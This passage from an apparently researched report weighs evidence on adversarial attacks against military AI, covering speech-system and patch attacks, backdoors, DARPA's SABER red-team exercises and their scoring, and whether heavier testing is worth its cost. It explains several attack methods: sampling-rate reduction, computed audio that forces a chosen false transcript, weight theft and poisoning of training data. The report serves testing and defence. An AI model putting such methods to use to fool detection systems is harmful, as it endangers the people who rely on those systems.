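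The RAND team's speech test supports this criticism, but its numbers make that support look stronger than it is. In the scenario, the enemy alters a voice message so that automated systems cannot identify the speaker but the intended listener can still understand it. The researchers altered clips from 100 Mandarin speakers in four ways and measured how often a speaker-identification model identified the speaker correctly.

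| Change to the recording | Type | Speaker identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82% |
| Lower volume | Crude | 75% |
| Faint computed noise | Computed | 70% |
| Added static | Crude | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | Crude | 32% |

The RAND team found that lowering a recording's sampling rate by 10% significantly reduced the model's accuracy, while people could not hear the difference. The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recording stores the strength of the sound. A recording can represent pitches only up to half that rate, so lowering it from 16,000 to 14,400 samples per second removes all sound between 7,200 and 8,000 hertz.

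The computed noise did worse than two of the crude changes, but its designers had made it to fool transcription models. The RAND team confirmed that the attack could succeed every time with full access to the transcription model. Noise computed to fool speaker identification might also have done much better than the noise in the table.

The researchers fed the altered files straight to the model, which also gave the computed attack an advantage it would lose in the field. When they sent clips through a small radio instead, both altered and unaltered recordings arrived with too much static to transcribe, so transcription failed even without an attack.

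A defender can detect crude changes to audio fairly easily. When the RAND team plotted statistical features of the clips, the three kinds of crude change formed separate groups, while the computed change was much harder to distinguish. A defender could also remove most of the advantage of the best crude method by reducing every recording to the same low sampling rate before analysis.

A computed attack can also produce a specific false transcript. The researchers recorded "we plan on retreating" and altered the recording so that the transcription model transcribed it as "continue forward", although people could hear no clear difference. Lowering the sampling rate might garble the transcript, but it would not let an attacker choose the new message.

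Newer computed attacks on speech systems need less access to the target model. Zhang and colleagues describe FAKEBOB, which queries a model without needing access to its internals. Its designers report success rates of 34% to 68% on models other than the one it queried, and 70% to 100% when a loudspeaker plays the sound to a microphone. The RAND team thinks such attacks may be close to military relevance, but notes that researchers typically test them in quiet rooms with the speaker and microphone side by side.

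### Crude and computed patterns in images

Several of the image studies described earlier included a simple control, such as a gray or random patch the same size as the computed pattern. These controls show how much of the effect an army might get without computing a pattern. The last column of the table gives the control's effect divided by the computed pattern's effect.

| Study | Measure | Control | Computed | Control as share of computed |
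|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemeire and colleagues, vehicles in radar images | Images misclassified | 7% | 69% | 11% |
| Thys and colleagues, pedestrians | Fall in recall | 13 points | 74 points | 17% |
| Wu and colleagues, people | Fall in average precision | 16 points | 53 points | 29% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, cars seen from aircraft | Fall in recall | 24 points | 61 points | 39% |
| Pathak and colleagues, vehicles seen from drones | Vehicles hidden | 53% | 84% | 63% |
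| Woo and Lee, cars seen from above | Fall in mAP | 36 points | 50 points | 72% |

The computed pattern had the larger effect in every study, so computing the pattern does add to its effect when it reaches the model intact. But the controls also had a comparatively large effect in the three studies that used ordinary photographs of vehicles from above, which are the most relevant to drones. There, covering part of the vehicle produced between 39% and 72% of the computed pattern's effect. All six comparisons used image files, so they are level 1 evidence and don't account for how much less effective computed patches were outdoors.

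An army can also use more crude material than these controls did. It can cover a whole truck with a net, park it under trees or drive it at night. A better comparison would give both methods the same budget and test them against the same drone. No study described so far has done this outdoors.

For an army that has already decided to paint its trucks, however, the calculation itself may take little effort. Suppose crude paint hides a truck from the AI in 25% of passes, while a computed design hides it in 80% if the design transfers to the enemy's model and 25% if it doesn't. With a 30% chance of transfer, the computed design hides the truck in 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 25%, or about 42% of passes. With a 5% chance, the figure is only about 28%, which may not justify the extra work of reproducing colors and shapes accurately on every truck. The case for computing a pattern therefore depends heavily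 on whether the army has a good substitute for the enemy's model.

Computed attacks would be most useful where crude methods fail. For example, an army might need a small marking that changes the model's output without covering the vehicle, or a disguise that makes the AI report a particular wrong object but looks unremarkable to the person checking the alert. It might also turn to computed patterns after the enemy has retrained its detectors on the usual stripes and nets.

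### Military interest in computed attacks

Some military researchers think the ability to fool AI will be worth having. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre (2023) argues that AI will make it harder for forces to hide and so increase the value of camouflage, deception and decoys. This applies to crude methods as much as to computed ones. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis written at the Marine Corps staff college, US Marine major Strom (2021) goes further and urges the United States to invest in military uses of attacks on machine learning.

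Strom starts from suppression, which means firing at enemy soldiers so that they take cover and stop shooting. Suppression works because people are afraid. Autonomous weapons feel no fear, so he concludes that troops will need to deceive them instead. He compares adversarial examples with data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. But he tested both on simulated data with simple classifiers, so his thesis is better evidence of military interest than of how the attacks would perform in battle. The Dutch study of patches for parked aircraft, which involved the country's defense ministry, is another sign of that interest.

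Evidence about China and Russia is much thinner. Strom writes that both countries are putting "tremendous effort" into fielding autonomous systems. That gives their opponents a reason to study deception, but it does not show that Chinese or Russian researchers are computing attacks. The painted trucks and tire-covered bombers suggest that Russian forces want to defeat machine vision, and so far they appear to have relied on paint and old tires. Neither country would have much reason to publicize a program for computing patches. Chinese and Russian technical journals and procurement records would be better evidence of whether one exists than reports about painted trucks.

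## How do armed forces test for these attacks now?

An ordinary accuracy test runs a model on labeled examples that its developers kept out of the training data and counts the correct answers. In adversarial testing, a team acting as the enemy tries to make the system fail. Suppose a detector finds 98% of vehicles in the open and 40% of those in deep shade. If 5% of the test images show vehicles in deep shade, the detector finds about 95% overall. An enemy who discovers the weakness will park all its vehicles in deep shade, and the detector will find only 40% of them.

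| What the testers decide | Accuracy test | Adversarial test of a military system |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | No attacker | Anything from the model's weights to almost nothing |
| Attacker's budget | None | Limits on time, money and equipment |
| Part attacked | None; images go straight to the model | The scene, sensors, data links, training data or model |
| Conditions | Whatever the test images show | Terrain, weather and movement at the test site |
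| Measure of failure | Wrong answers | A failed or delayed mission |

The last row can change the result completely. A patch that hides a truck in 60% of frames looks effective in an accuracy test, but a drone with a tracker may still reach the truck. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI module may not correlate directly with how the whole system performs in operation.

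### Pentagon rules and staff

The US Defense Department distinguishes developmental tests, which take place while engineers are building a system, from operational tests, which try the system in conditions close to its intended use. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals, includes a "red team", a team that acts as the enemy, in its definition of operational testing.

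The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the defense secretary's senior adviser on operational tests (Alexander, 2023, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*). Under Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, DOT&E evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met standards for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". This wording could cover an adversarial patch, but it also covers jamming and cyberattacks, so it does not guarantee that anyone will test a weapon against a patch.

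DoD then issued more specific documents. Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DoD published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and a guidebook for autonomous systems (DoD, 2025) in September. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks explain how to do it.

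The methods are less settled than the rules. DoD's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an official web page, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging". A testing team can therefore be required to consider enemy action without an agreed way to decide how many patterns to try or how much knowledge to assume the attackers have.

The Pentagon's cyber testing is much further along than its AI testing. Bastian (2025), in slides for companies interested in SABER, lists six phases of cyber tests. In the first two, testers establish the security requirements and map the places where an enemy could get in. In the next two, they look for weaknesses with the developers and attack the system during development. The last two are operational phases, a cooperative search for weaknesses and a full adversarial assessment. For AI, Bastian describes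 the first two phases as only conceptual and the third as isolated work, and he lists no equivalent of the other three. He also says the department had no testing ground where a team could combine physical, digital and cyber attacks on AI, and no proper guidelines for certifying such teams. Bastian manages SABER, so he had a reason to emphasize the gaps it would fill.

DOT&E also has fewer people to do this work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff roughly in half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The order affected the office's work on all weapons, not just AI.

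### The National Academies on Air Force testing

In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a report on Air Force testing, a committee of the US National Academies found that existing research considers adversarial attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and that these are unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's protected systems. The committee was more worried about ordinary cyberattacks, which could give an enemy access to the training data, the model or its output.

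The committee based this finding on the protections that Air Force systems normally have, and it did not report a field trial in which patches failed. It also said that an enemy could get around those protections by using camouflage, or by developing an attack on a more accessible model that also works on the target. It therefore recommended research on two separate scenarios. In the first, the enemy relies on camouflage, concealment and denial without breaking into any network. In the second, the enemy tries to break in first.

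The committee also found that researchers mostly measure attacks on standard public datasets, which do not adequately simulate operational attacks. Even on these datasets, nobody fully understands the trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance. Defenses built for known attacks do not work against novel ones. The committee added that how adversarial attacks affect people working with AI is poorly understood. It recommended that the Air Force fund research on the robustness trade-off under operational conditions and study ways to keep a system working during an attack, including direct human intervention.

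Testers cannot check exhaustively for some attacks. In a backdoor attack, an enemy corrupts the training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a small symbol on a vehicle. A black-and-white symbol of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible designs, or about 10³⁰. The committee suggests testing the safeguards instead. Testers would make the model fail with a simulated backdoor and check whether a separate monitoring program detects the failure.

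Testers face a similar problem with patches. If a team tries 50 patterns and none works, the enemy may still find a 51st that does. The failed attacks show only that the team did not find a weakness with the time and knowledge it had.

The effect of an attack also depends on the mission. The committee notes that a system for selecting targets may need high precision even if it misses some objects, while a surveillance system may need high recall. A decoy that produces many false boxes could therefore ruin a targeting system but be only a nuisance in surveillance, where analysts expect to discard false alarms.

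### What GARD left behind

Before it turned to field tests, DARPA funded work on defenses through a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which began in about 2020. GARD's researchers looked for defenses that would work against many kinds of attack, including ones the designers had not anticipated. The program also supported public tools for checking such defenses. These include Armory, which runs attacks and defenses under the same settings so that researchers can compare them, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses that IBM researchers had started. GARD also produced APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in ordinary surroundings.

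These tools make it easier to repeat another team's test, which is useful because Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce every published attack. But a software library cannot show what happens when a drone approaches a patch through haze. Bastian cites the toolbox in his slides but still concludes that no adequate tools exist for testing military AI in operational conditions.

### SABER's test vehicles

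DARPA created SABER to fill this gap. According to DARPA, adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and the ability to assess deployed military systems for such weaknesses is limited. This lack of evidence does not suggest that the attacks would fail. The call for proposals describes earlier results as an upper bound on the attacks' effectiveness and calls it an open question whether they would reach that bound in practice. DARPA was justifying a new program, but its account is consistent with the outdoor trials and product tests described earlier.

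SABER consists of two exercises, each against an existing system.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under attack | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar and radar | Cameras and possibly a thermal camera |
| Vehicle's mission | Drive across terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
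| Attackers' aim | Reduce its average speed | Make the mission fail |
| Approach | Along predictable paths | From any direction |

The ground vehicle's sensors make it harder to fool, but attackers can predict roughly where it will pass and place a patch at the right height and angle. The drone has fewer kinds of sensor, but it can approach from directions the attackers did not design the patch for.

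Only the second exercise resembles hiding a truck from a drone. In the first, attackers try to confuse a vehicle about its position or the ground ahead, for example by making open ground look impassable. A false obstacle that stops the vehicle for a minute would count as a success but would show little about whether paint can hide a tank.

The systems contain small models that classify or detect things, and DARPA excluded generative AI. DARPA told bidders that the attackers would have to consider several sensors and that the assessment would include a human supervisor's decisions. It also planned to experiment with how conspicuous an attack is. Few of the image studies described earlier covered any of these points.

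### Eight places to attack

SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes Bastian's view that work on attacks against AI has been "overly focused on the model". His slides mark eight places where an enemy could attack a drone's AI:

- the environment, to corrupt data that the developers will later use for training
- the sensors
- the link from the sensors to the stored data
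- the database
- the model itself
- the data feed to the model while it is in use
- the model's answers, which an enemy can probe to learn about the model or its training data
- the scene during a mission, where an enemy can place an adversarial patch or the trigger for a backdoor

The attackers can combine these. For example, they might break into a vehicle's computer, copy the model's weights, compute a patch from them and put it beside the road. DARPA allows this and also lets attackers change the weights directly. It does not let them take over the steering without attacking the AI, since that would be an ordinary cyberattack.

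The wide choice of attack methods makes the exercises more realistic but the results harder to interpret. If a vehicle slows down because someone altered its weights, the exercise shows that the network needs better protection but provides no evidence about patches. To be useful, public results would have to give a separate success rate for each method.

SABER will also vary what the attackers know. According to the call for proposals, they will get no passwords, model weights or planted backdoors in advance. In answers to bidders published later that month, DARPA described white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" levels of access. Gray-box access usually means partial knowledge of the model. DARPA does not define "hidden-box" there, but it presumably means that the attackers cannot even send inputs to the model and see its outputs.

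If DARPA runs the same attack at several of these levels, it will in effect repeat, on a complete system, RAND's test of how much an attacker's knowledge of the model matters. RAND's black-box attack on tiny digital images did nearly as much damage as its white-box attack. A much larger difference between the two in the field would show that keeping a model secret protects it better than RAND's figures suggest.

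### Scoring the attackers

DARPA will score the attackers by a measure it calls AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T is the time needed to prepare and carry out the attack, and C is its cost, both scaled between 0 and 1. The three weights, θ, add to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in the exercise. A higher score is better for the attackers.

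Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are 0.5 for performance (P) and 0.25 each for time (T) and cost (C). An attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 16 km/h, so P is 0.8. If T is 0.6 and C is 0.4, the score is 1 / (0.4 + 0.15 + 0.1), or 1.54. The attackers then find a faster and cheaper way to produce the same effect, which lowers T and C to 0.1 each. The score rises to 1 / 0.45, or 2.22, although the vehicle still travels at 16 km/h.

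That is an increase of 44%, more than the 40% that DARPA hopes to see by the last experiment of each exercise. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the attacks do more damage, and readers would need to see P on its own to find out. But counting time and cost does address RAND's complaint that researchers ignore whether anyone could use their attacks. It would also allow a fair comparison between a computed patch and a cheap tarpaulin, if the attackers try both.

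Bastian's slides define P differently for the drones, as the mission failure rate under attack divided by the success rate without an attack. Suppose an attack lowers the success rate from 80% to 40%. Under the definition in the call for proposals, P falls from 1 to 0.5 and the attackers' score improves. Under the slides' definition, P rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and their score gets worse. DARPA presumably intends the definition in the call for proposals.

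Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the attackers use only existing tools. This experiment may be the best test of whether published attacks work in the field, because the attackers will not yet have adapted their methods to the vehicle.

The later experiments are meant to test Bastian's hypothesis that a team with the new tools can assess a system more effectively than a team without them. But the attackers will have had months to learn how the vehicle behaves, and that experience alone could raise their score. Comparing them with a second team that had equal practice but only the old tools would separate the two effects, but the published plan does not include such a team.

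A week may also be too short to measure anything but large effects. Suppose a drone flies 20 missions without an attack and 20 with one, and the attack lowers its true success rate from 80% to 50%. A standard statistical test would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. The attackers could get more information from each flight by recording when the detector and tracker failed, even on missions that succeeded.

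### Plans and results so far

DARPA originally expected to start SABER in November 2025. The defense company BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for the program, dated February 1, 2026 (SAM Daily, 2026). The software company Kitware announced its own two-year, $4 million contract on May 4 (Kitware, 2026). Kitware is leading the development of physical attacks and will take part in field tests, so the methods will probably include printed patterns.

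The schedule allows four months for preparation, nine for the ground vehicle, nine for the drone and two for final documents. If the 24 months began with the BAE Systems contract, the ground vehicle exercise runs from about June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from about March to November 2027. One or two experiments on the ground vehicle may have taken place by early October 2026, but web and news searches found no published test results. The program has so far published plans, targets and contracts.

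Results may remain secret after the exercises end. Participants need at least a Secret clearance to attend the experiments, and DARPA must approve any publication. An army has good reason to hide a successful attack on a vehicle it still uses, or a failed attack that would reveal which defenses work.

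## How strongly does the evidence support heavier adversarial testing?

The evidence supports more adversarial testing of military AI, mainly of complete systems outdoors. It gives much less reason to run more computed attacks on image files. Advocates and sceptics of testing mostly accept the same experiments but disagree about how likely an enemy is to use such attacks, how quickly a defender could respond, and how much harm a delay would do.

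### The case for more testing

In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) argue that operators may know what a trained model was supposed to learn but cannot be sure what it did learn, so nobody can remove every weakness in advance. They recommend having red teams attack systems, continuing to test any system that learns while in use, and letting a person override it. Both worked at the RAND Corporation, which published the sceptical report by Zhang and colleagues three years later.

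Waltzman and Szayna open with an invented story in which a targeting system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire and US tanks fire on their own side. They based it on a real event involving tanks without computer vision, so people can evidently make such mistakes too. A fair test would therefore compare the AI with a human crew facing the same trick.

Another argument is that nobody has measured the risk. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER program, says in DARPA's announcement that researchers have not fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause harm on the battlefield. Zhang and colleagues attacked cameras, radar and speech systems separately, so their results don't show what combined attacks could do.

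A rival also has a motive to search for weaknesses. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes Chinese military writing on "counter-AI warfare", which treats an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power as targets. A 2024 study by researchers from China's People's Liberation Army lists adversarial attacks and backdoors among the methods. In an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of troops. The decoys fooled the other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. When that side fired at the decoys, it revealed the positions of its guns, and it lost more than half of its fire units.

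The Zhurihe exercise is good evidence that the PLA practices deceiving AI, although Defense One doesn't report how many errors the AI made. It is weaker evidence about computed patches, because the deception relied on decoys. Many of the Chinese products in the article are also physical decoys or camouflage, such as inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. One exception is RealAI's RealSafe, a program that automatically builds inputs to fool models and tests how well the models resist them. RAND's conclusion about hiding doesn't apply to the kind of deception used at Zhurihe.

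Finally, every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and each has an independent 10% chance of failing. About 100 will fail, and the number will almost never exceed 130. If the drones all run one model, and there is a 10% chance that the enemy has a pattern that reliably fools it, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 fail. The average loss is the same in both cases. But a commander can make up for 100 failures by sending more drones, and extra drones don't help if they all share the weakness.

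This argument follows from how software is copied. The National Academies committee gives it some support, warning that attacks developed on accessible models may also work on protected ones. However, to fool every drone, a pattern would have to work from each drone's angle and distance, and a repaired model can also be copied to all of them.

### Does weak field transfer argue against testing?

Zhang and colleagues object mainly that attacks that work on image files mostly fail outdoors. Smith and Ingram also write that academic attacks may fail in real situations, but they cite the RAND report for this, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. DARPA accepts that laboratory results may not carry over and concludes that testing under realistic conditions is needed.

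When attacks fail in outdoor trials, it is less likely that an enemy can exploit that system, so testing it is less valuable. But such failures also show that results on image files are a poor guide to results outdoors, which makes outdoor tests more valuable than digital ones. In Woo and Lee's study, for example, strips around a car worked better than a roof patch in image files but worse outdoors. If attacks kept failing in many varied outdoor trials, further testing would become hard to justify. RAND's trial is too narrow to justify stopping, because it used one Jeep, three detectors of the same design and one method of computing patches.

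The lack of a confirmed battlefield success is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system has a weakness an enemy could exploit. If many teams tested it and published their results, a real weakness might have an 80% chance of being publicly reported. The absence of a report would then lower the probability of a weakness from 30% to 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 8%. If few teams test it and most keep their results secret, the chance of a report might be only 10%, and the absence of one would lower the probability from 30% to about 28%.

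The second set of numbers is probably closer to the truth, because DARPA describes a limited ability to test deployed systems. The National Academies committee recommends classifying some of this research because an enemy's systems may be open to similar attacks. But the lack of public reports is not evidence of danger either, since a secret record could contain mostly failed attacks.

### Would an enemy choose something cheaper?

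An enemy has little reason to compute a patch if an easier method works. For speech, Zhang and colleagues consider the easiest choice to be a combination of static, lower volume and a lower sampling rate. Smith and Ingram similarly write that once an attacker has broken into a network, it is often easier to attack the AI's software than to compute adversarial examples.

This objection weakens the case for testing against computed patches, but it is also a reason to test against nets, decoys and break-ins. Ordinary security assessments may not be enough for break-ins. According to Smith and Ingram, hackers have traditionally tried to gain privileges, move through a network or steal data. Someone attacking AI might instead slow the model down or flood its output with false alarms, and traditional assessments often overlook these aims. So even if RAND is right about patches, an army could still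 need more adversarial testing.

### Can fixes after fielding replace tests before it?

Zhang and colleagues expect defenders to handle many attacks by retraining. They draw a lesson from electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers repeatedly found ways to defeat each other's radios and radars. The advantage went to the side that was faster to notice when its equipment had been defeated, withdraw it and replace it. On this view, an army could field AI early and repair it as the enemy finds weaknesses.

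But developers can't begin a repair until someone notices the attack. Suppose an attack hides two vehicles a day, and developers need 10 days to retrain the model and install the new version. If analysts notice the attack after 3 days, it hides 26 vehicles in total. If they notice after 90 days, it hides 200. Cutting the repair time from 10 days to 1 would reduce either total by 18 vehicles, which is 69% of the total if analysts notice after 3 days but only 9% if they notice after 90.

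Decoys are easier to notice than hidden targets, because a wasted missile or a false alarm draws attention. Zhang and colleagues point out that false alarms also give the defender examples for retraining. Defenders can therefore rely more on later fixes and less on early testing for decoys than for hiding, unless the first mistake would be as serious as firing on friendly troops.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that people watch the algorithms for patterns of failure so that they notice hiding attacks sooner, an approach they call responsive AI support. How well this works depends on how much time those people have. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that in Operation Epic Fury, a recent US campaign, the military used AI to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one target every 86 seconds on average, which leaves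 people little time to look for what the AI missed.

The enemy can also exploit retraining. The National Academies committee warns that data collected during operations includes whatever the enemy chose to show the sensors. An enemy who understands how the army retrains its model could show the sensors things that make the next version worse.

### The cost of delay and the race with China

The Pentagon's leaders argue against delay. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, says in a strategy memo of January 9, 2026, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Pete Hegseth, who issued the memo, lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". He set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and he wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public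 release. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks".

Hegseth's memo calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Operators will probably find many problems that developers missed. But the Department of War plans to judge these efforts by how much people use the systems and by their effect on missions, and neither measure is likely to reveal a truck that the AI never reported.

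Critics reply that rushing can slow adoption. The War on the Rocks article argues that operators learn to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody has mapped its failures. It also reports that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority projects. The department had by then given itself the power to waive testing requirements, so those requirements were probably not the only cause of delay. The article is about generative models, so its argument applies to target recognizers only by analogy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* adds that moving too quickly without safeguards could expose weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

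Some testing could also become faster. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, wants a system that evaluates new models as they come out. It would run automated attacks, simulate failing networks, and compare how people and AI perform separately and together. This could greatly shorten tests that need only a computer, such as attacking a language model with hostile prompts, but it would save much less time in physical tests, such as flying a drone over a painted truck.

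The memo describes a race against "adversaries" without naming China. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that US security officials and experts worry about falling behind China, while many Chinese defense experts believe their own military is behind. Bresnick reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles and focused on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. In those 59, Chinese experts worry about untrustworthy systems and seem to consider the PLA's standards and testing too weak.

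If they are right, a few months of US testing would do less harm than the memo implies. But the newest of these articles dates from 2022, and Bresnick cautions that even PLA authors may not know about the military's latest work. The same articles could also support Hegseth, since they describe AI as a chance for China to overtake the United States.

Rivalry with China is also a reason to study attacks. A 2021 opinion article in Breaking Defense reports that none of the 350 unclassified Chinese military contracts in its authors' study focused on building resilient networks or secure datasets. It recommends that the United States learn to exploit weaknesses in Chinese AI and make its own AI more robust. An attack that fools a US detector may also fool a Chinese one, so some red-team work could serve both purposes.

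### What is a test worth?

A simple formula shows how much these disagreements matter:

share of loss averted = p · u · f · (1 − r)

Here p is the chance that a system has an exploitable weakness, u is the chance that an enemy uses it if it exists, and f is the chance that a test finds the weakness and developers fix it. The share of the loss that a fix after fielding would have prevented anyway is r. If p is 0.3, u is 0.2, f is 0.5 and r is zero, testing prevents 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 3%, of the loss at stake.

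All the numbers in this example and the table are invented. Suppose the loss at stake is $1 billion, the test costs $5 million, and each month of delay costs $10 million in lost military benefit. The test then averts an expected loss of $30 million, which justifies a delay of up to (30 − 5) / 10 = 2.5 months. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Share of loss averted | Longest delay worth accepting |
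|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2.5 months |
| Weakness less likely (p = 0.05) | 0.5% | None |
| Weakness more likely (p = 0.6) | 6% | 5.5 months |
| Enemy use less likely (u = 0.02) | 0.3% | Test not worth its cost |
| Enemy use more likely (u = 0.8) | 12% | 11.5 months |
| Poor test (f = 0.1) | 0.6% | 3 days |
| Good test (f = 0.9) | 5.4% | 4.9 months |
| Later fix prevents most of the loss (r = 0.8) | 0.6% | 3 days |

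Weak field transfer lowers p, cheaper options lower u, and fast retraining raises r. Because these factors multiply, several moderate objections can combine into a strong one. With p and u at 0.1 and f and r at 0.5, testing averts 0.25% of the loss, or $2.5 million, which is less than the test costs.

The cost of delay matters just as much. If each month of delay costs $50 million, the original numbers justify a delay of only about two weeks. If each month costs $1 million, they justify about two years. An army at war may lose soldiers every month it lacks a useful drone. In peacetime, a two-month delay does harm mainly if fighting starts before the army has caught up, while a fix protects the system for as long as the army uses that model. Hegseth would probably reply that delay also slows learning, so an army that starts late may stay behind. Running the tests during training or limited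 use would avoid some of this harm.

Nobody has good estimates of p or u for a military system. The first few realistic tests are therefore worth more than the formula implies, because they would show whether p is closer to 0.05 or 0.6, and the army could use that result to decide whether to test its other systems.

### How should an army spend its test budget?

Zhang and colleagues recommend beginning with a realistic threat assessment. For each system, assessors should ask whether the enemy wants to interfere with its mission, what the enemy could plausibly do to the AI's output and at what cost, and what the defender could do in response and at what cost. This can rule out some tests with little effort. For example, a drone that carries only a thermal camera does not need to be tested against printed colors.

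The remaining money can go to several kinds of test.

| Kind of test | What the testers change | What it can find | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variation | Weather, season, terrain, dirt on the sensor | Failures that need no enemy | Deliberate deception |
| Crude alterations | Paint, nets, decoys, unusual movement | Tricks that troops can try at once | Weaknesses that need computation to find |
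| Computed worst cases | Patterns computed on the model or a substitute | Weaknesses that nobody would guess | Whether the pattern works outdoors |
| Complete-system trials | Any of these, against the whole system and its operators | Effects on the mission | Rare failures, because trials are few |
| Retests after updates | The version of the model or sensor software | Weaknesses that an update creates or restores | Attacks missing from the test set |

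If a system has not been tested against natural variation, that testing should be funded first. The National Academies committee notes that a model with no training data from freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold. Dirt on a sensor or an update to its software can also change the data. These failures can happen without an enemy, so u is effectively 1. With the other numbers unchanged, testing averts 15% of the loss instead of 3%. But DARPA says researchers have already done a significant amount of work on natural changes, so extra money may achieve more elsewhere.

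That extra money is probably best spent on testing against crude alterations. Russian troops have already painted trucks and put tires on aircraft, and eight Marines got past a detector without using any computation. These tests also cost little to add to training that an army already does. Defense One recommends including real and fake targets in every major exercise and giving the opposing force its own deception equipment and AI-enabled reconnaissance.

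Computed attacks are most useful as a search tool, because a computer can try far more patterns than a drone crew can. Suppose a digital trial costs $10, a printed one $500 and a flight $20,000. Trying 1,000 patterns digitally, printing 20 and flying 3 would cost $80,000, while flying all 1,000 would cost $20 million. Testers should print a varied set of designs instead of the top 20, because the pattern that works best in image files may not work best outdoors. They should also fly a plain or random pattern of the same size as a control.

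Complete-system trials cost the most, so they should go to systems whose failure would do the most harm. They are the only tests in the table that show whether a tracker, a second sensor or an operator makes up for the detector's mistake. Retests can be much cheaper, because a team can run each new version of the model on saved recordings from earlier trials and fly again only after a major change to the model or sensors. If the department actually adopts new models within 30 days of release, it will need automated retests for most of them. Saved recordings don't fully replace flights, because they can't show how a drone would have moved in response to the new model.

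Zhang and colleagues also recommend keeping model parameters and training data from the enemy, but they advise weighing the benefits of secrecy against its drawbacks. Heavier testing makes secrecy harder because more people handle the models and the team accumulates working attacks. The National Academies committee warns that test data alone could help an enemy find ways to make a system fail. A testing team should therefore protect its recordings and successful attack patterns as carefully as it protects the model's weights.

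The committee also suggests considering "battle reserve" models, which an army would presumably keep out of use until a war. An enemy could not study such a model in advance, but operators would also have no chance to discover its weaknesses in routine use, so it would need especially thorough testing before the war.
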